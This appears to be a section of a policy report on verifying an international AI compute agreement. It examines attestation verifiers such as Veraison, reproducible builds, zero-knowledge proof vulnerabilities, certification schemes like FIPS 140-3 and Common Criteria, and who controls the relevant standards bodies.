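| Veracruz | Lets parties that distrust one another compute together | Research project |
| Veraison | Supplies components for attestation verifiers | Active; seeking more support |
| VirTEE | Provides tools to start, attest and manage TEEs | Stage not listed |

A regime could use several of these but would have to plan for changes in the hardware they run on. Gramine, for example, began with Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX). Intel has announced that its next Xeon platform, Diamond Rapids, will be the last to support SGX, with security updates continuing into the early 2030s. Gramine's developers are moving to Intel's newer TDX and have asked the Consortium for money to bring that version to production quality.

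The Consortium's Attestation Special Interest Group meets every two weeks. It works on making different protected environments interoperable and on adding attestation to existing login and access-control systems. Such work can become a standard. For example, members of a related group on workload identity wrote an extension that links a program's identity to its attestation and submitted it to the IETF as a draft.

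A third group writes governance guidance and has published a pattern for governing attestation verifiers. It also plans a pattern for confidential AI training, which would be directly relevant to an AI agreement. However, the Confidential Computing Consortium reported in June 2026 that the group was struggling with low participation.

### One piece of evidence in Veraison

Of the 14 projects, Veraison comes closest to what an inspectorate would need. It provides components, under a permissive open-source licence, from which an organisation can build its own attestation verifier. A common core handles messages and storage, and a separate plugin handles each type of hardware. The chip designer Arm started the project and later donated it to the Consortium, according to Arm's *Veraison*.

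Suppose an inspectorate uses Veraison to check a server with Arm's TEE technology, CCA. The manufacturer first submits a CoRIM manifest, and the CCA plugin extracts and stores its trust anchors and reference values. Appraisal then takes six steps, most of which Veraison describes in the guide to its services:

1. The inspectorate or the server submits evidence to the verification service in a challenge-and-response exchange with a nonce.
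2. The core passes the evidence to the CCA plugin, which reads the format and extracts the claims.
3. The plugin uses these claims to find the correct trust anchor and checks the signature.
4. It retrieves the reference values and compares them with the claims, such as the hash of the server's firmware.
5. The operator's own appraisal policy can then change the outcome, for example by rejecting firmware that the manufacturer still accepts.
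6. Veraison records the outcome in an EAR, signs it and returns it to whoever submitted the evidence.

The first step allows both the passport and the background-check model, depending on who submits the evidence. Veraison's code includes sample data and a test script that can submit evidence under either model, so engineers from each state could try the whole process without special hardware. The fifth step is harder to standardise. Appraisal policies have no common format, so an inspectorate that moved to another verifier would probably have to rewrite them.

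An EAR from Veraison can be correct without showing which program the machine is running. Oracle (2025) presented an example EAR alongside its plugin for SEV-SNP, AMD's TEE technology. The hardware and the protection of its memory both received a 2 (affirming), but the other six categories, including executables, received a 0, meaning the verifier makes no claim about them.

### Supported hardware and known users

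Veraison's strongest support is for Arm platforms and TPMs. In August 2024, pkg.go.dev's *scheme* (2024) listed six implemented schemes, all for Arm technology, TPMs or device identities compatible with DICE. A Veraison talk that year also included SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, although some of the formats it listed were still in progress. Oracle has since written Veraison's SEV-SNP plugin, and the project has a tool that generates reference values for SEV-SNP.

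None of these lists includes a scheme for GPUs, which is a serious gap for verifying a limit on training. Arm engineer Deshpande (2026) explains in *Challenges of Remote Attestation for Confidential Computing (CC) Workloads* that a machine that trains models contains a CPU and one or more GPUs, each with its own root of trust and its own attestation. A server with one CPU and eight GPUs would therefore produce nine sets of evidence. The inspectorate would have to write a GPU plugin or send the GPU evidence to another verifier. The IETF draft *RATS Many-Verifiers* (May 2026) covers the second approach, in which several verifiers appraise parts of one machine.

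Veraison has a fairly broad group of developers. According to the Linux Foundation's *Confidential Computing Consortium (CCC)*, it had 202 contributors from 55 organisations in April 2026, and its weekly meetings are open to anyone. Its funding is less secure. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Welcome to the November 2025 Newsletter* (2025) reports that the Technical Advisory Council allocated money for managing the project in 2026, but the Governing Board then approved a smaller budget and the council warned that it might have to revise its plans. In October 2026 Veraison was still asking for help with infrastructure, project management and mentoring.

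The known deployments are mostly tests. Linaro, an engineering organisation that works on Arm software, runs a public verifier built from Veraison components. Arm's *Use the verification service* calls the verifier experimental and says it accepts evidence from emulated Arm platforms. Oracle has deployed Veraison on its version of Linux, but its presentation does not name a production service. The Veraison project warns that its reference implementations will not be production quality, and that its simplest installation is neither hardened nor able to handle heavy traffic. An inspectorate could start from this code, but it would have to pay engineers to finish, secure and maintain its own version.

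Trustee is another open-source attestation project and belongs to the Confidential Containers community. Red Hat, Intel, IBM and others started Confidential Containers in 2021 to bring TEEs to Kubernetes, the most common software for managing applications across many servers. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation promoted Confidential Containers to incubation in July 2026 (CNCF, 2026). The Consortium scheduled a presentation on Trustee for a council meeting in December 2025 and suggested in its newsletter that the project might help users work with the growing variety of attestation services.

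Veraison and Trustee both run their plugins inside the part of the verifier that everyone has to trust, so a malicious plugin for one chip could interfere with results for others. This weakness would matter to rival states. *TrustMee* (2026) proposes that each machine supply a signed verification component with its evidence. The verifier would authenticate the component and run it in a sandbox. This would keep a malicious component from interfering with other results, but the component would still decide whether its own type of machine passed. The inspectorate would therefore need to read the component before accepting its author's signature.

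### Who runs the attestation verifier

Most customers do not want to build an attestation verifier, and many rely on a service such as NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service or Microsoft's Azure Attestation. A chip manufacturer is well placed to offer such a service because it usually learns of firmware flaws early, can update the reference values quickly and already has staff who understand the hardware.

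Under an AI agreement, a company running the verifier from one of the rival states could see evidence about the other's data centres, and its government could order it to reject honest machines or approve dishonest ones. If the inspectorate ran its own verifier, it would control the appraisal policy and the evidence. Each state could also run a copy of the verifier on the same inputs and check that the results matched.

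The inspectorate would still need certificates and current reference values from the manufacturer. Veraison notes that getting them normally requires a business relationship, so a manufacturer that stopped cooperating could gradually make an independent verifier useless. The agreement would have to oblige manufacturers to supply these data, preferably to all parties at the same time.

Cloud companies have also become harder to exclude from attestation. With early SGX systems, a customer could often keep the cloud provider largely out of the process. In May 2026 the Consortium's council discussed how this has changed for protected virtual machines and accelerators, where cloud-provided components may contribute evidence, endorsements and reference values. Arm's *Deploying Veraison on AWS* shows users how to set up their own verifier on Amazon's cloud, but an inspectorate that did this would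 again be relying on a US company. It would do better to use machines that all parties had examined.

In his outlook for 2026, Mike Bursell, the Confidential Computing Consortium's executive director, wrote that the industry still had to work out what kinds of organisation should run attestation verification services, how they should charge and who should manage the policies.

### Closed code beneath an open verifier

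An open-source verifier often checks the hashes of closed-source programs. If a manufacturer publishes the hash of its GPU firmware, the inspectorate can confirm that a chip has loaded that firmware, but only someone with the source code can readily tell what it does. Processors also depend on microcode, low-level code that controls how the chip carries out instructions. Manufacturers generally distribute microcode as signed files without the source. They have published the source of some security firmware, but outsiders would still have to trust that the chip's circuits behave as documented.

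The cloud provider usually chooses the firmware that starts a protected virtual machine. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI observed in 2025 that users therefore cannot fully verify the software they depend on. Under an AI agreement, the declaring party might own the data centre and choose this firmware itself.

Nathaniel McCallum of AMD presented one solution to the Consortium's council in 2026. His Portable Machine Image format packages the firmware with the customer's software and specifies exactly how to launch them. Any compliant system produces the same measurement from the same image, so two states could agree on one reference value for several data centres. McCallum's demonstration used a boot program of about 12,000 lines of code. The common alternative, OVMF, has 3.6 million lines, far more than an inspectorate could realistically read.

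The software that manages virtual machines may also be closed source. Microsoft uses OpenVMM in millions of virtual machines on Azure, but OpenVMM was not yet fully open source in February 2026. Microsoft has committed to moving it to a neutral home, as the Consortium requires.

Keystone was probably the Consortium's most promising project for a TEE that is open at a deeper level, because it is built for RISC-V, an architecture for which anyone may design a processor. The council gave Keystone emeritus status, which leaves a verification regime with fewer options, although others could revive the archived code.

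### Reproducible builds

Source code is only useful to an inspectorate that can connect it to the program on the machine. Compilers often add the date, folder names or other details of the computer that built the program, so two honest engineers can compile the same code and get files with different hashes.

A reproducible build removes these differences. For the metering program, the parties could proceed as follows:

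1. They agree on one version of the source code and read it.
2. They fix the compiler, its settings and every library the program uses, and replace variable details such as dates with constants.
3. Each state builds the program on its own computers.
4. They compare the hashes. If these are identical, the shared hash becomes a reference value.

If one state had secretly added a function to its copy, that copy's hash would differ. The method cannot find a flaw that both states overlooked in the source, and it can miss a malicious compiler if both states use the same one. They could reduce the second risk by using separately developed compilers to rebuild the agreed compiler from its source code and checking that the results match.

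For a TEE, the parties also have to calculate the measurement that the hardware should report once the program has loaded. Veraison has a tool that does this for Arm CCA. It also lists a repository for a tool that generates reference values from evidence a machine has already produced. This is convenient for a company that trusts its own server, but dangerous for an inspectorate. If the declaring party had altered that machine, the inspectorate would record the altered program as the approved one.

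### Code and test vectors for proofs

A test vector is a fixed input together with the output that a correct program must produce. The two IRTF drafts rely heavily on them. In the Fiat–Shamir draft, they take up about a third of the 50 pages. They cover the process in stages, from the hash function and the application identifier to the encoding of numbers and finally complete proofs. If a program gives the wrong answer, its developer can see which stage went wrong.

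The drafts describe their algorithms in Python-like pseudocode, which engineers can translate into their preferred language. Orrù and Yun keep the source of the text and a list of known issues in a public repository, where a regime's experts could follow changes.

As in the Sigma draft, some of the vectors are deliberately faulty. These are important because a flawed verifier may work perfectly for years until somebody tries to cheat. For example, if a message begins with a four-byte number giving its length, an attacker can set that number to the maximum, 4,294,967,295. A program that adds 4 to include the length field itself, using 32-bit arithmetic, will get 3 and may treat the message as tiny. Orrù and Yun recommend further tests in which developers take a valid proof and flip bits, add bytes or replace the prover's messages one at a time.

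NIST's call requires reference implementations, which would give the inspectorate programs it could run immediately. But the teams are proposing different proof systems, so agreement between two implementations would not show that either was correct.

A proof of a training run would need a much larger proving system. Halo 2, gnark and Plonky3 are open-source examples that developers already use. Each has its own formats, so a verifier for gnark cannot check a proof from Plonky3. The IRTF drafts could help with parts of these systems. The Fiat–Shamir draft includes sumcheck, a building block of many modern proof systems, as an example, but its tests would not check a system's constraints or polynomial commitments.

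Size also makes mistakes more likely. Orrù and Yun attribute vulnerabilities in gnark and Plonky3 to software leaving messages out of the hash or processing them in the wrong order, errors their draft is meant to prevent. They suggest hashing each message in the same function call that reads or writes it, so that a programmer cannot easily do one without the other.

An inspectorate could concentrate on checking the proof verifier, which is usually much smaller than the prover, and the constraints that express the statement being proved. A flaw in the prover might leak the declaring party's secrets or make an honest proof fail, but it could not make a correct verifier accept a false statement.

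### The value of a second implementation

Two programs that follow the same specification should give the same answer to every input. If they disagree, at least one is wrong or the specification is ambiguous, and the parties can investigate before anyone exploits the difference. The IETF applies this principle by requiring at least two independent, interoperating implementations before a Proposed Standard can become an Internet Standard.

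Suppose each of two attestation verifiers wrongly accepts one in 1,000 forged messages. If their errors are unrelated, both will accept the same forgery only one time in a million. In practice, the benefit of using two verifiers is likely to be smaller, because programmers often misread the same difficult passage of the specification in the same way or use the same library.

Veraison has libraries for CoRIM and CMW in both Go and Rust, and for EAR in Go, Rust and Python. Comparing them could reveal simple coding errors, but the same project maintains them all. SPDM is a better example of independent implementations. The Confidential Computing Consortium reports that developers of its Rust implementation tested it against DMTF's libspdm, including the new algorithms meant to resist quantum computers. A verification regime would still have to check whether the same people had worked on both.

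For rival states, a second implementation also reduces the need to trust the first. Each state could write or commission a verifier, run it on the same evidence and accept a result only when both verifiers agreed. This would add some work. The cluster in the earlier example produces 245,760 daily reports in 30 days, so if each verifier wrongly rejected one report in 10,000, the inspectorate would have to resolve about 49 false alarms, compared with 25 for a single verifier. The agreement should treat a disagreement between verifiers as a reason to examine the software first, not as evidence that the declaring party has cheated.

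## What audits and certificates establish

The third premise of the case for reuse, that independent scrutiny supports the code and hardware, is only partly true. Reviewers have found and published many flaws in proof software, and governments run established schemes for certifying cryptographic products. However, the manufacturer usually pays for certification, and outsiders seldom see the full results. The criteria also often assume that the owner of a machine wants to protect it, but under an AI agreement the owner may be the party under suspicion.

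### Five forms of scrutiny

Products described as "audited" or "certified" may have gone through very different examinations.

| Form | What reviewers examine | Who usually pays | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public review | A specification | The reviewers' employers, or nobody | The drafts and the comments |
| Code audit | One version of a program, within an agreed scope | The developer | A report, if the developer releases it |
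| Formal verification | A mathematical model of a design or program | Research funders or the developer | Often the theorem and its proof |
| Laboratory certification | A product, against published criteria | The manufacturer | A certificate and a summary |
| Sustained attack | Products in use | The attackers, or the developer through rewards | Only the flaws that the finders disclose |

A state that distrusts the other parties will prefer evidence it can check itself. Its experts can take part in a public review and rerun a formal proof on their own computers. With a laboratory certificate, the state has to rely on the laboratory, the certifying body and a test report it will probably never see.

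Public review depends on volunteers with the right expertise. Orrù and Yun thank nine people for reviewing and contributing to their Fiat–Shamir draft. At least two of them have studied how such systems fail. Opal Wright co-wrote a 2023 paper on attacks against faulty versions of the Fiat–Shamir transformation, and David Wong worked with Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024) on *SoK*, a survey of vulnerabilities in zk-SNARKs. An inspectorate would struggle to find reviewers better qualified than these volunteers, but it could pay the volunteers to spend more time on the work.

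Blockchain companies use proof systems to protect large sums, so the systems face sustained attack, and their record under it offers some reassurance. Chaliasos and colleagues report rewards of up to $500,000 for finding a single vulnerability. In early 2024 they knew of no publicly disclosed case in which a criminal had exploited a SNARK flaw. They add that the privacy of these systems can make an attack hard to detect. A state that found a flaw would also have good reason to keep it secret until it needed to cheat.

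The IETF, the Confidential Computing Consortium and ZKProof review work but do not certify products. The IETF's IESG approves documents. To graduate, a Consortium project needs successful production use and a council vote, neither of which is a security audit. ZKProof's comment periods would expose a specification to many cryptographers, but code that implemented it would need its own review. An inspectorate therefore has to get evidence about products from other schemes.

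### NIST's cryptographic module validation

NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security announced the Cryptographic Module Validation Program in 1995. A cryptographic module is the hardware or software within a larger product that encrypts and signs data and stores keys. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), US federal agencies must treat data as unprotected if the module that encrypts it has not been validated. Manufacturers who want to sell to the US government therefore have a strong reason to get their modules validated.

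Validation has four main steps:

1. The manufacturer signs a contract with an accredited laboratory and supplies the module and its documentation, as NIST (2016) explains.
2. The laboratory tests the module against FIPS 140-3, the US standard. FIPS 140-3 takes its requirements from ISO/IEC 19790 and its test methods from ISO/IEC 24759.
3. The laboratory pays a fee to NIST and waits for a reviewer. NIST's *Modules In Process List* shows the status of each module.
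4. The US and Canadian authorities review the laboratory's report, raise any questions and issue the certificate.

ISO/IEC 24759 turns each requirement into a statement that must be true of the module, then lists what the manufacturer has to document and what the tester has to do. This makes results from different laboratories fairly comparable, but it also directs the tester towards known requirements, so a flaw that no requirement covers could go undetected. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) describe the programme as validating "third-party assertions" that modules satisfy the standard.

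For an AI agreement, validation could provide useful evidence about the part of a chip that stores its attestation key. ISO/IEC 19790 has four security levels across 11 areas and covers settings from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected location. An inspectorate would need to check the level as well as the certificate, since a module validated at a low level may have undergone few physical tests. NIST publishes each module's security policy and validation history. But the manual protects proprietary information that the laboratory exchanges with the two governments, so another state should not expect to read the full report.

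Zero-knowledge proofs do not currently fit the validation programme well. NIST replaces the international standard's list of approved functions with its own, and Brandão and Peralta place these proofs among the techniques that NIST has not specified. A laboratory could validate the hash function inside a proof system without establishing anything about the proofs.

The process can also be slow and expensive. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that certification can cost more than $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months. In slides from October 2025, Lawlor (2025) of Lightship Security, a testing company, counted 236 modules in process and only seven validations in August and September combined. At that rate, clearing the queue would have taken more than five and a half years. He reported that the programme planned to shorten reviews for some modules and hoped to eliminate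 the queue by mid-2026.

Delays would be particularly awkward after a flaw is discovered, because an inspectorate might have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a corrected version without a certificate. The manual has separate routes for security fixes and for changes that do not affect security, but a changed module still has to go through one of them. Certificates can also lapse when the rules change. Lawlor gave 22 September 2026 as the expiry date for all certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2.

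Rival states may object to the certifying authorities themselves. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, the program's Canadian partner is a branch of the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency. A state under inspection could reasonably ask whether such a body would disclose every weakness it found.

### Common Criteria and firmware reviews

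Common Criteria, standardised as ISO/IEC 15408, covers a wider range of products, from smart cards to operating systems. The manufacturer starts with a document listing the threats the product should resist and the assumptions about its surroundings. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product against this document, usually at the manufacturer's expense, and a national body issues the certificate. About 30 countries recognise one another's certificates up to an agreed level of assurance. China is not one of them, so a US–China agreement would need a separate arrangement.

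An evaluation's assumptions can matter more than its assurance level. An evaluation of network equipment may assume that the owner keeps it in a secure room and appoints trustworthy administrators. This is sensible for a bank that buys a router to protect its own data, but for a data centre under inspection it would rule out the main threat, which is the owner. Evaluations of smart-card chips are more relevant because they often include skilled physical attacks by someone who holds the card. However, a smart card is much smaller and simpler than an AI accelerator, so protecting the card successfully would not show that the same protection is practical for the accelerator.

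The Open Compute Project, through which companies share designs for data-centre hardware, runs a firmware review programme called S.A.F.E. to address the closed code that many attestation systems rely on. A device manufacturer pays an approved security company to examine the firmware and its source code. The reviewer produces a short public report that identifies the firmware by its hash, and the manufacturer keeps the detailed findings.

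An attestation verifier could compare that hash with the one in a machine's evidence. If they matched, the inspectorate would know that an outside expert had examined the firmware on that machine, even if its own staff could not. This is better than a manufacturer's assurance, but the inspectorate would still rely on a company that the manufacturer paid. It would have more reason to accept the result if each side could choose a reviewer.

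### Fiat–Shamir errors since 2012

Proof systems have many publicly documented failures. One recurring error is leaving part of the statement out of the Fiat–Shamir hash. Orrù and Yun cite a 2012 paper by Bernhard, Pereira and Warinschi that described this error and its consequences for Helios, an electronic voting system.

Ten years later, the security company Trail of Bits reported a group of similar vulnerabilities under the name Frozen Heart. One affected software for Bulletproofs, a proof system often used for range proofs, that left public values out of the hash. Frozen Heart also affected implementations of PLONK. Chaliasos and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to incomplete descriptions in the original papers, so programmers could introduce it while following the published design.

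In May 2025 the Solana Foundation, which supports the Solana blockchain, described a bug in its ZK ElGamal Proof program, which checks proofs about encrypted values. The program had omitted some values from the hash, so a skilled attacker could have forged proofs. Orrù and Yun also cite a 2026 vulnerability in Plonky3 in which different messages could lead to the same challenge. Programmers have repeated the error even though it was publicly known.

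A precise specification should help with this. The draft requires software to hash the whole statement and to encode it so that two different inputs cannot produce the same bytes. For example, if a program simply joins the statement's fields, the pairs "SV1", "22" and "SV12", "2" both become "SV122". A fixed length for each field, or a separator that cannot occur inside a field, removes the ambiguity.

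### Flaws across the whole proof system

Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 vulnerabilities reported between 2018 and 2024 and sorted them by where the flaw occurred and which of the three basic properties of a proof it could break. A circuit is the set of equations that expresses one proof statement. The integration layer is the application around the proof system, such as the program that receives a proof and acts on it.

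| Where the flaw occurred | Soundness | Completeness | Zero knowledge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 94 | 5 | 0 | 99 |
| Back end | 17 | 3 | 3 | 23 |
| Integration | 11 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| Front end | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| All | 124 | 14 | 3 | 141 |

About 88% of the flaws affected soundness, meaning a proof verifier could accept a false statement. Soundness flaws are the most worrying type for an inspectorate. A completeness flaw can make an honest declaring party's proof fail, which would cause a dispute, but both sides would notice it.

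Of the 99 circuit flaws, 95 were under-constrained circuits, whose equations allow solutions that the programmer did not intend. Suppose that a declaring party may use at most 10 units of computation. It proves that the amount used, *u*, and the amount left over, *r*, add up to 10. With the small modulus of 23 from the earlier Schnorr example, the circuit checks that

*u* + *r* = 10 modulo 23.

An honest party that used 7 units enters 7 and *r* = 3, and the check succeeds. A dishonest party that used 15 units enters 15 and *r* = 18. These add up to 33, which also equals 10 modulo 23, so the proof verifier accepts a false claim. An extra constraint that keeps *r* between 0 and 10 fixes this. Tests with honest inputs would never reveal that the constraint is missing, because they pass with or without it.

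The most common cause was a mistake in translating ordinary program logic into equations, which accounted for 34 cases. In another 25, the programmer did not limit an input, often because they expected another part of the system to do it. Fourteen circuits calculated a value correctly but never required the prover to use it. Chaliasos and colleagues partly blame the programming languages, some of which lack basic features such as data types.

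Audits supplied 101 of the survey's 141 vulnerabilities, so they do find serious problems. The count does not show what share of all problems they find, because audit reports were the survey's main source. Of the 75 audit reports that contained SNARK vulnerabilities, only five mentioned tools designed for these systems, and ten mentioned conventional testing tools. Much of the work evidently depended on people reading code, and a verification regime should expect the same for its own circuits.

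Many of the surveyed reports did not demonstrate a working attack, so some of the flaws may have been impossible to exploit. Chaliasos and colleagues also relied on public reports, which may over-represent mistakes that auditors know how to recognise.

### Flaws that a specification could prevent

A specification of a proof system would mainly help with the 23 back-end flaws, 16 of which were in proof verifiers. Clear rules, and tests that use deliberately faulty proofs, could catch many of these flaws before release. Even preventing all 23 would remove only 16% of the vulnerabilities in the survey.

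Standard circuits, such as those ZKProof's Plonkish group plans for hashes and signatures, could prevent some of the others. Reuse also has risks, since nine of the circuit flaws arose when developers used an existing component unsafely. One component in the circomlib library, for instance, was designed only for the arithmetic of one elliptic curve, BN254. The standard would have to state such conditions clearly, and ideally the software would enforce them.

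The regime would have to prevent the remaining flaws through its own design and review. Ten of the 13 integration flaws involved missing checks on inputs. Another type lets someone reuse a proof, which in a blockchain could let a thief withdraw the same deposit repeatedly. A developer under an AI agreement might use such a flaw to present one valid proof as evidence for two training runs. The circuit for a training limit would also be new, so decades of experience with hash functions or signatures would be little help in judging whether its equations matched the agreement.

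Some developers reduce the risk by accepting a result only if two different proof systems, or a proof system and a TEE, agree on it, although a disagreement can then stop the whole system.

### Formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a design or program has a stated property for every possible input. A small program called a proof checker can confirm each step. Rival states can each run the checker themselves, so they do not need to trust the people who wrote the proof. They still have to agree that the theorem expresses the right property and that its assumptions match the real system.

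Several tools apply this approach to circuits. One of them, Picus, tries to prove that a circuit is not under-constrained. The survey found five cases in which auditors used specialised tools, and they used Picus in four of them. Such tools often work poorly on large circuits because finite-field arithmetic is hard to analyse automatically. A training circuit would be much larger than most circuits that developers write today.

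ZKProof has considered verifying a complete proof system. *One-Pager* (Rouach, 2024), compiled in June, outlines a plan to start with Groth16, which is widely used and relatively simple. The project would connect the mathematical proof in the original paper to the working code, including the elliptic-curve calculations. Participants had not yet chosen among several variants of Groth16. They reported that the Ethereum Foundation was willing to spend up to $20 million on a broader formal verification programme.

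The survey's 16 flaws in proof verifiers suggest that a verifier is easier to get wrong than one participant claimed when he doubted the value of verifying it alone. He argued more convincingly that a correct verifier is not enough if the protocol itself has a weakness. Groth16 also needs a secret random value during its initial setup, and anyone who keeps that value can forge proofs. Formal verification of the code would not show that the people responsible had destroyed the secret value.

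Formal verification was still an active research topic in 2026. It was one of the six main themes of ZKProof's workshop in Rome that May, alongside tools and zero-knowledge virtual machines, which prove the execution of ordinary programs. A verified virtual machine could help a regime because programmers could write the proof statement in a familiar language, but the parties would still need to show that their program counted operations correctly.

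For attestation, researchers have concentrated on attested TLS, which combines remote attestation with the protocol that secures most internet connections. Sardar, who wrote the draft security guidelines for RATS, and other researchers have used automated tools to search models of these protocols for attacks. They found that a client could receive valid evidence while connected to a different machine from the one it meant to reach, because earlier designs too readily treated genuine evidence as proof of identity.

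These findings have influenced the IETF's work on binding evidence to a particular connection. That work could directly help an inspectorate, which needs to know which of the 8,192 accelerators in a declared cluster has responded. But the analysis assumes that the hardware keeps its keys secret.

### Physical access and what remains unproved

Researchers with physical access have defeated commercial TEEs from several leading manufacturers. Intel and AMD have responded that such physical attacks are outside their products' threat models, so they do not claim to provide the protection that an inspectorate would need most.

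Their position is reasonable for many commercial customers. A cloud company guards its buildings, and it would lose business if customers learned that it had attacked their data. A declaring party that wants to hide a training run has different incentives. It may have months to prepare and can buy identical chips to practise on. With a government's support, it could also afford specialists and equipment that few criminals could.

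A certificate for commercial use is based on a laboratory's examination of a sample of the product, so it does not show that each chip in the data centre is still in its original condition or that every signing key has remained secret since the chip left the factory. The certificate would not normally cover the metering program or the developer's training code. If the evaluation assumed a trustworthy owner, its conclusion might not apply to the data centre at all.

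The scale of the cluster gives the inspectorate some protection. Suppose the developer altered chips to report 40% of their peak rate while working at full speed. Each chip could hide about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations in 30 days, so about 1,030 altered chips, or 13% of the cluster, would push the declared run of 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations over the limit of 10²⁵. If each alteration required careful laboratory work, altering that many chips would be a large operation, and inspectors who examined 50 chips at random would have a better than 99.8% chance of selecting at least one altered chip. They would also have to recognise the alteration, which they would not learn to do from commercial certification. A flaw that software alone could exploit might take little more effort to use on 1,030 chips than on one, and it would leave nothing for a physical inspection to find.

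## Who controls the standards, the code and the keys

The fourth premise of the case for reuse is that no party can control the system against the others. This holds fairly well for specifications and open-source code, because a state that objects to a new version can keep using the old one, but it fails for the root keys behind today's chips. A few manufacturers hold those keys, and they are subject to the laws of individual states.

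The three bodies differ a good deal in how they make decisions.

| | Confidential Computing Consortium | IETF | ZKProof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Anyone in the projects, but only member organisations in the consortium itself | Anyone, as an individual | Anyone in the workshops and working groups |
| Who decides | A Governing Board, on which most seats come with a $60,000 annual fee | Working group chairs, then the IESG | Five teams that choose their own members |
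| Who pays | Members, through annual dues | The Internet Society, sponsors and people who attend meetings | Sponsors and partner organisations |
| Who owns the text or code | Contributors, under each project's open-source licence | The authors and the IETF Trust | Contributors, under a Creative Commons licence |
| How to appeal | No procedure in the charter | Up to four levels, ending with the Internet Architecture Board | No published procedure |

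### Votes and money in the Confidential Computing Consortium

The Confidential Computing Consortium is legally a fund within the Linux Foundation, a US nonprofit. Its charter, last amended in May 2025, is part of the Linux Foundation's *The Confidential Computing Consortium Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement*. The Governing Board sets the budget, can establish conformance programmes and shares with the Technical Advisory Council the power to admit new projects. Each project has its own charter and makes its own technical decisions. Engineers can contribute to a project without joining the consortium or the Linux Foundation, according to slides from the consortium's formation (Confidential Computing Consortium, 2023). A Chinese engineer and a US engineer could therefore both work on Veraison, the attestation project, without their employers paying membership fees.

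Companies must pay for votes on the Confidential Computing Consortium's board. A Premier member pays $60,000 a year, commits to an initial two years, and appoints one voting representative to the board and another to the Technical Advisory Council. A company with 5,000 or more employees must also pay at least $20,000 a year for Linux Foundation membership, which brings its total to at least $80,000 a year. General members pay between $5,000 and $30,000, depending on their size, and elect one board representative for every ten members, up to four. Government bodies can join free as Associate members, but they cannot vote or stand for the board. A state's inspectors could therefore attend and contribute, but could not vote on which projects receive money.

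In June 2026 the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Leadership* page listed ten board representatives, eight from Premier members (AMD, Google, Huawei, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and TikTok) and two from General members (Hushmesh and Rivos). Each representative has one vote. Half of them make a quorum, and decisions need a simple majority of those present, so three votes could settle a matter if only five representatives attended. Amending the charter required two-thirds of the whole board, or seven votes, and the Linux Foundation's approval. Not counting TikTok, US companies held eight seats, so they had enough votes to amend the charter over the objections of Huawei and TikTok. The US companies compete with one another and have little reason to vote as a national bloc in ordinary business, although a government order could give them one.

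The charter doesn't limit the number of Premier members, and the board may not exclude applicants on unreasonable or discriminatory grounds. In October 2026 the Confidential Computing Consortium announced that a company called Alpha Compute had joined as a Premier member and would vote on both bodies. These rules protect companies from rival states, but they also allow a determined state to buy influence. Eleven new Premier members would hold a majority over the ten existing votes, for $660,000 a year in consortium fees. The charter treats a company and its subsidiaries as a single member but has no similar rule for separate companies that one government owns or directs.

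A majority of this kind could cut a project's funding or refuse to admit new projects, but it could not insert a change into Veraison. The budget is not large. Eight Premier members contribute $480,000 a year, of which the Linux Foundation takes 9% for administration. The smaller budget for 2026 put both Veraison's management funding and a planned security audit of SPDM Tools in doubt, the Confidential Computing Consortium reported. An inspectorate that relied on such an audit would do better to pay for it directly.

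The Linux Foundation's powers are more lasting than any one member's. Under the charter, it has final authority over the use of the consortium's funds, and the chair can ask it to help resolve a tied vote. It or an affiliate also holds the projects' trademarks, so an inspectorate could copy Veraison's code but might need a different name for a modified version. In August 2026 the consortium's executive director wrote that the Linux Foundation could act as the projects' "steward" under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act and handle communications with the authorities. Board meetings are private unless the board decides otherwise, and a company that loses a vote has no formal route of appeal.

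A regime should also consider the Confidential Computing Consortium's commercial purpose when asking for its advice. One of the board's special interest groups exists to inform and influence regulation and standards. The consortium describes that group's analysis as neutral between vendors, but an analysis that treats TEE vendors equally could still favour TEEs over other methods of verification. NVIDIA, which makes most of the accelerators used for AI, was especially prominent in 2026, when its employees were vice-chair of the board and chairs of the technical and outreach committees. The technical committee's chair has said he will not stand again.

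### The founders of 2019 and the board of 2026

Five of the consortium's 16 founding members were Chinese companies. The Linux Foundation's *Confidential Computing Consortium Establishes Formation with Founding Members and Open Governance Structure* (2019) lists Alibaba and Huawei as two of the seven Premier members, alongside Arm, Google Cloud, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat. Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent were among the nine General members.

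Of the seven founding Premier members, Google, Huawei, Intel and Microsoft still had representatives on the board in June 2026, but Alibaba, Arm and Red Hat did not. AMD, Meta, NVIDIA and TikTok now had seats too. TikTok, which ByteDance created, became a Premier member in March 2024 (Confidential Computing Consortium, 2024). If TikTok counts as Chinese, Chinese companies had two of the seven Premier seats in 2019 and two of the eight in 2026. Board seats indicate influence but don't show the whole membership, since a company without a seat may still be a General member.

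Huawei and TikTok also had representatives on the Technical Advisory Council. Under the plan in the consortium's early slides, a supported project could earn a seat on the council by reaching certain milestones. Under the current charter, only Premier members appoint the council's voting members. The engineers who maintain a project can observe the meetings, but the Premier members, which pay the highest fee, make the funding recommendations.

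### Rough consensus and appeals in the IETF

The IETF has no members and sells no votes. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and people take part as individuals, whatever their employer. The chairs look for rough consensus instead of counting votes, because there is no fixed electorate. Rough consensus means that the group has considered and answered the technical objections, even if some people still disagree. Twenty employees of one company who repeat the same opinion should not outweigh one engineer whose objection nobody has answered, though much depends on the chairs, who judge whether an answer was good enough.

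An IETF standard also needs the approval of the IESG, whose members are called area directors. One director can hold up a document with a formal objection until the authors resolve it or the other directors override it. A nominating committee selects the directors. Its ten voting members are drawn at random from volunteers who have recently taken part in IETF meetings. A company can improve its chances in the draw by sending many engineers to meetings, but no more than two voting members may have the same employer.

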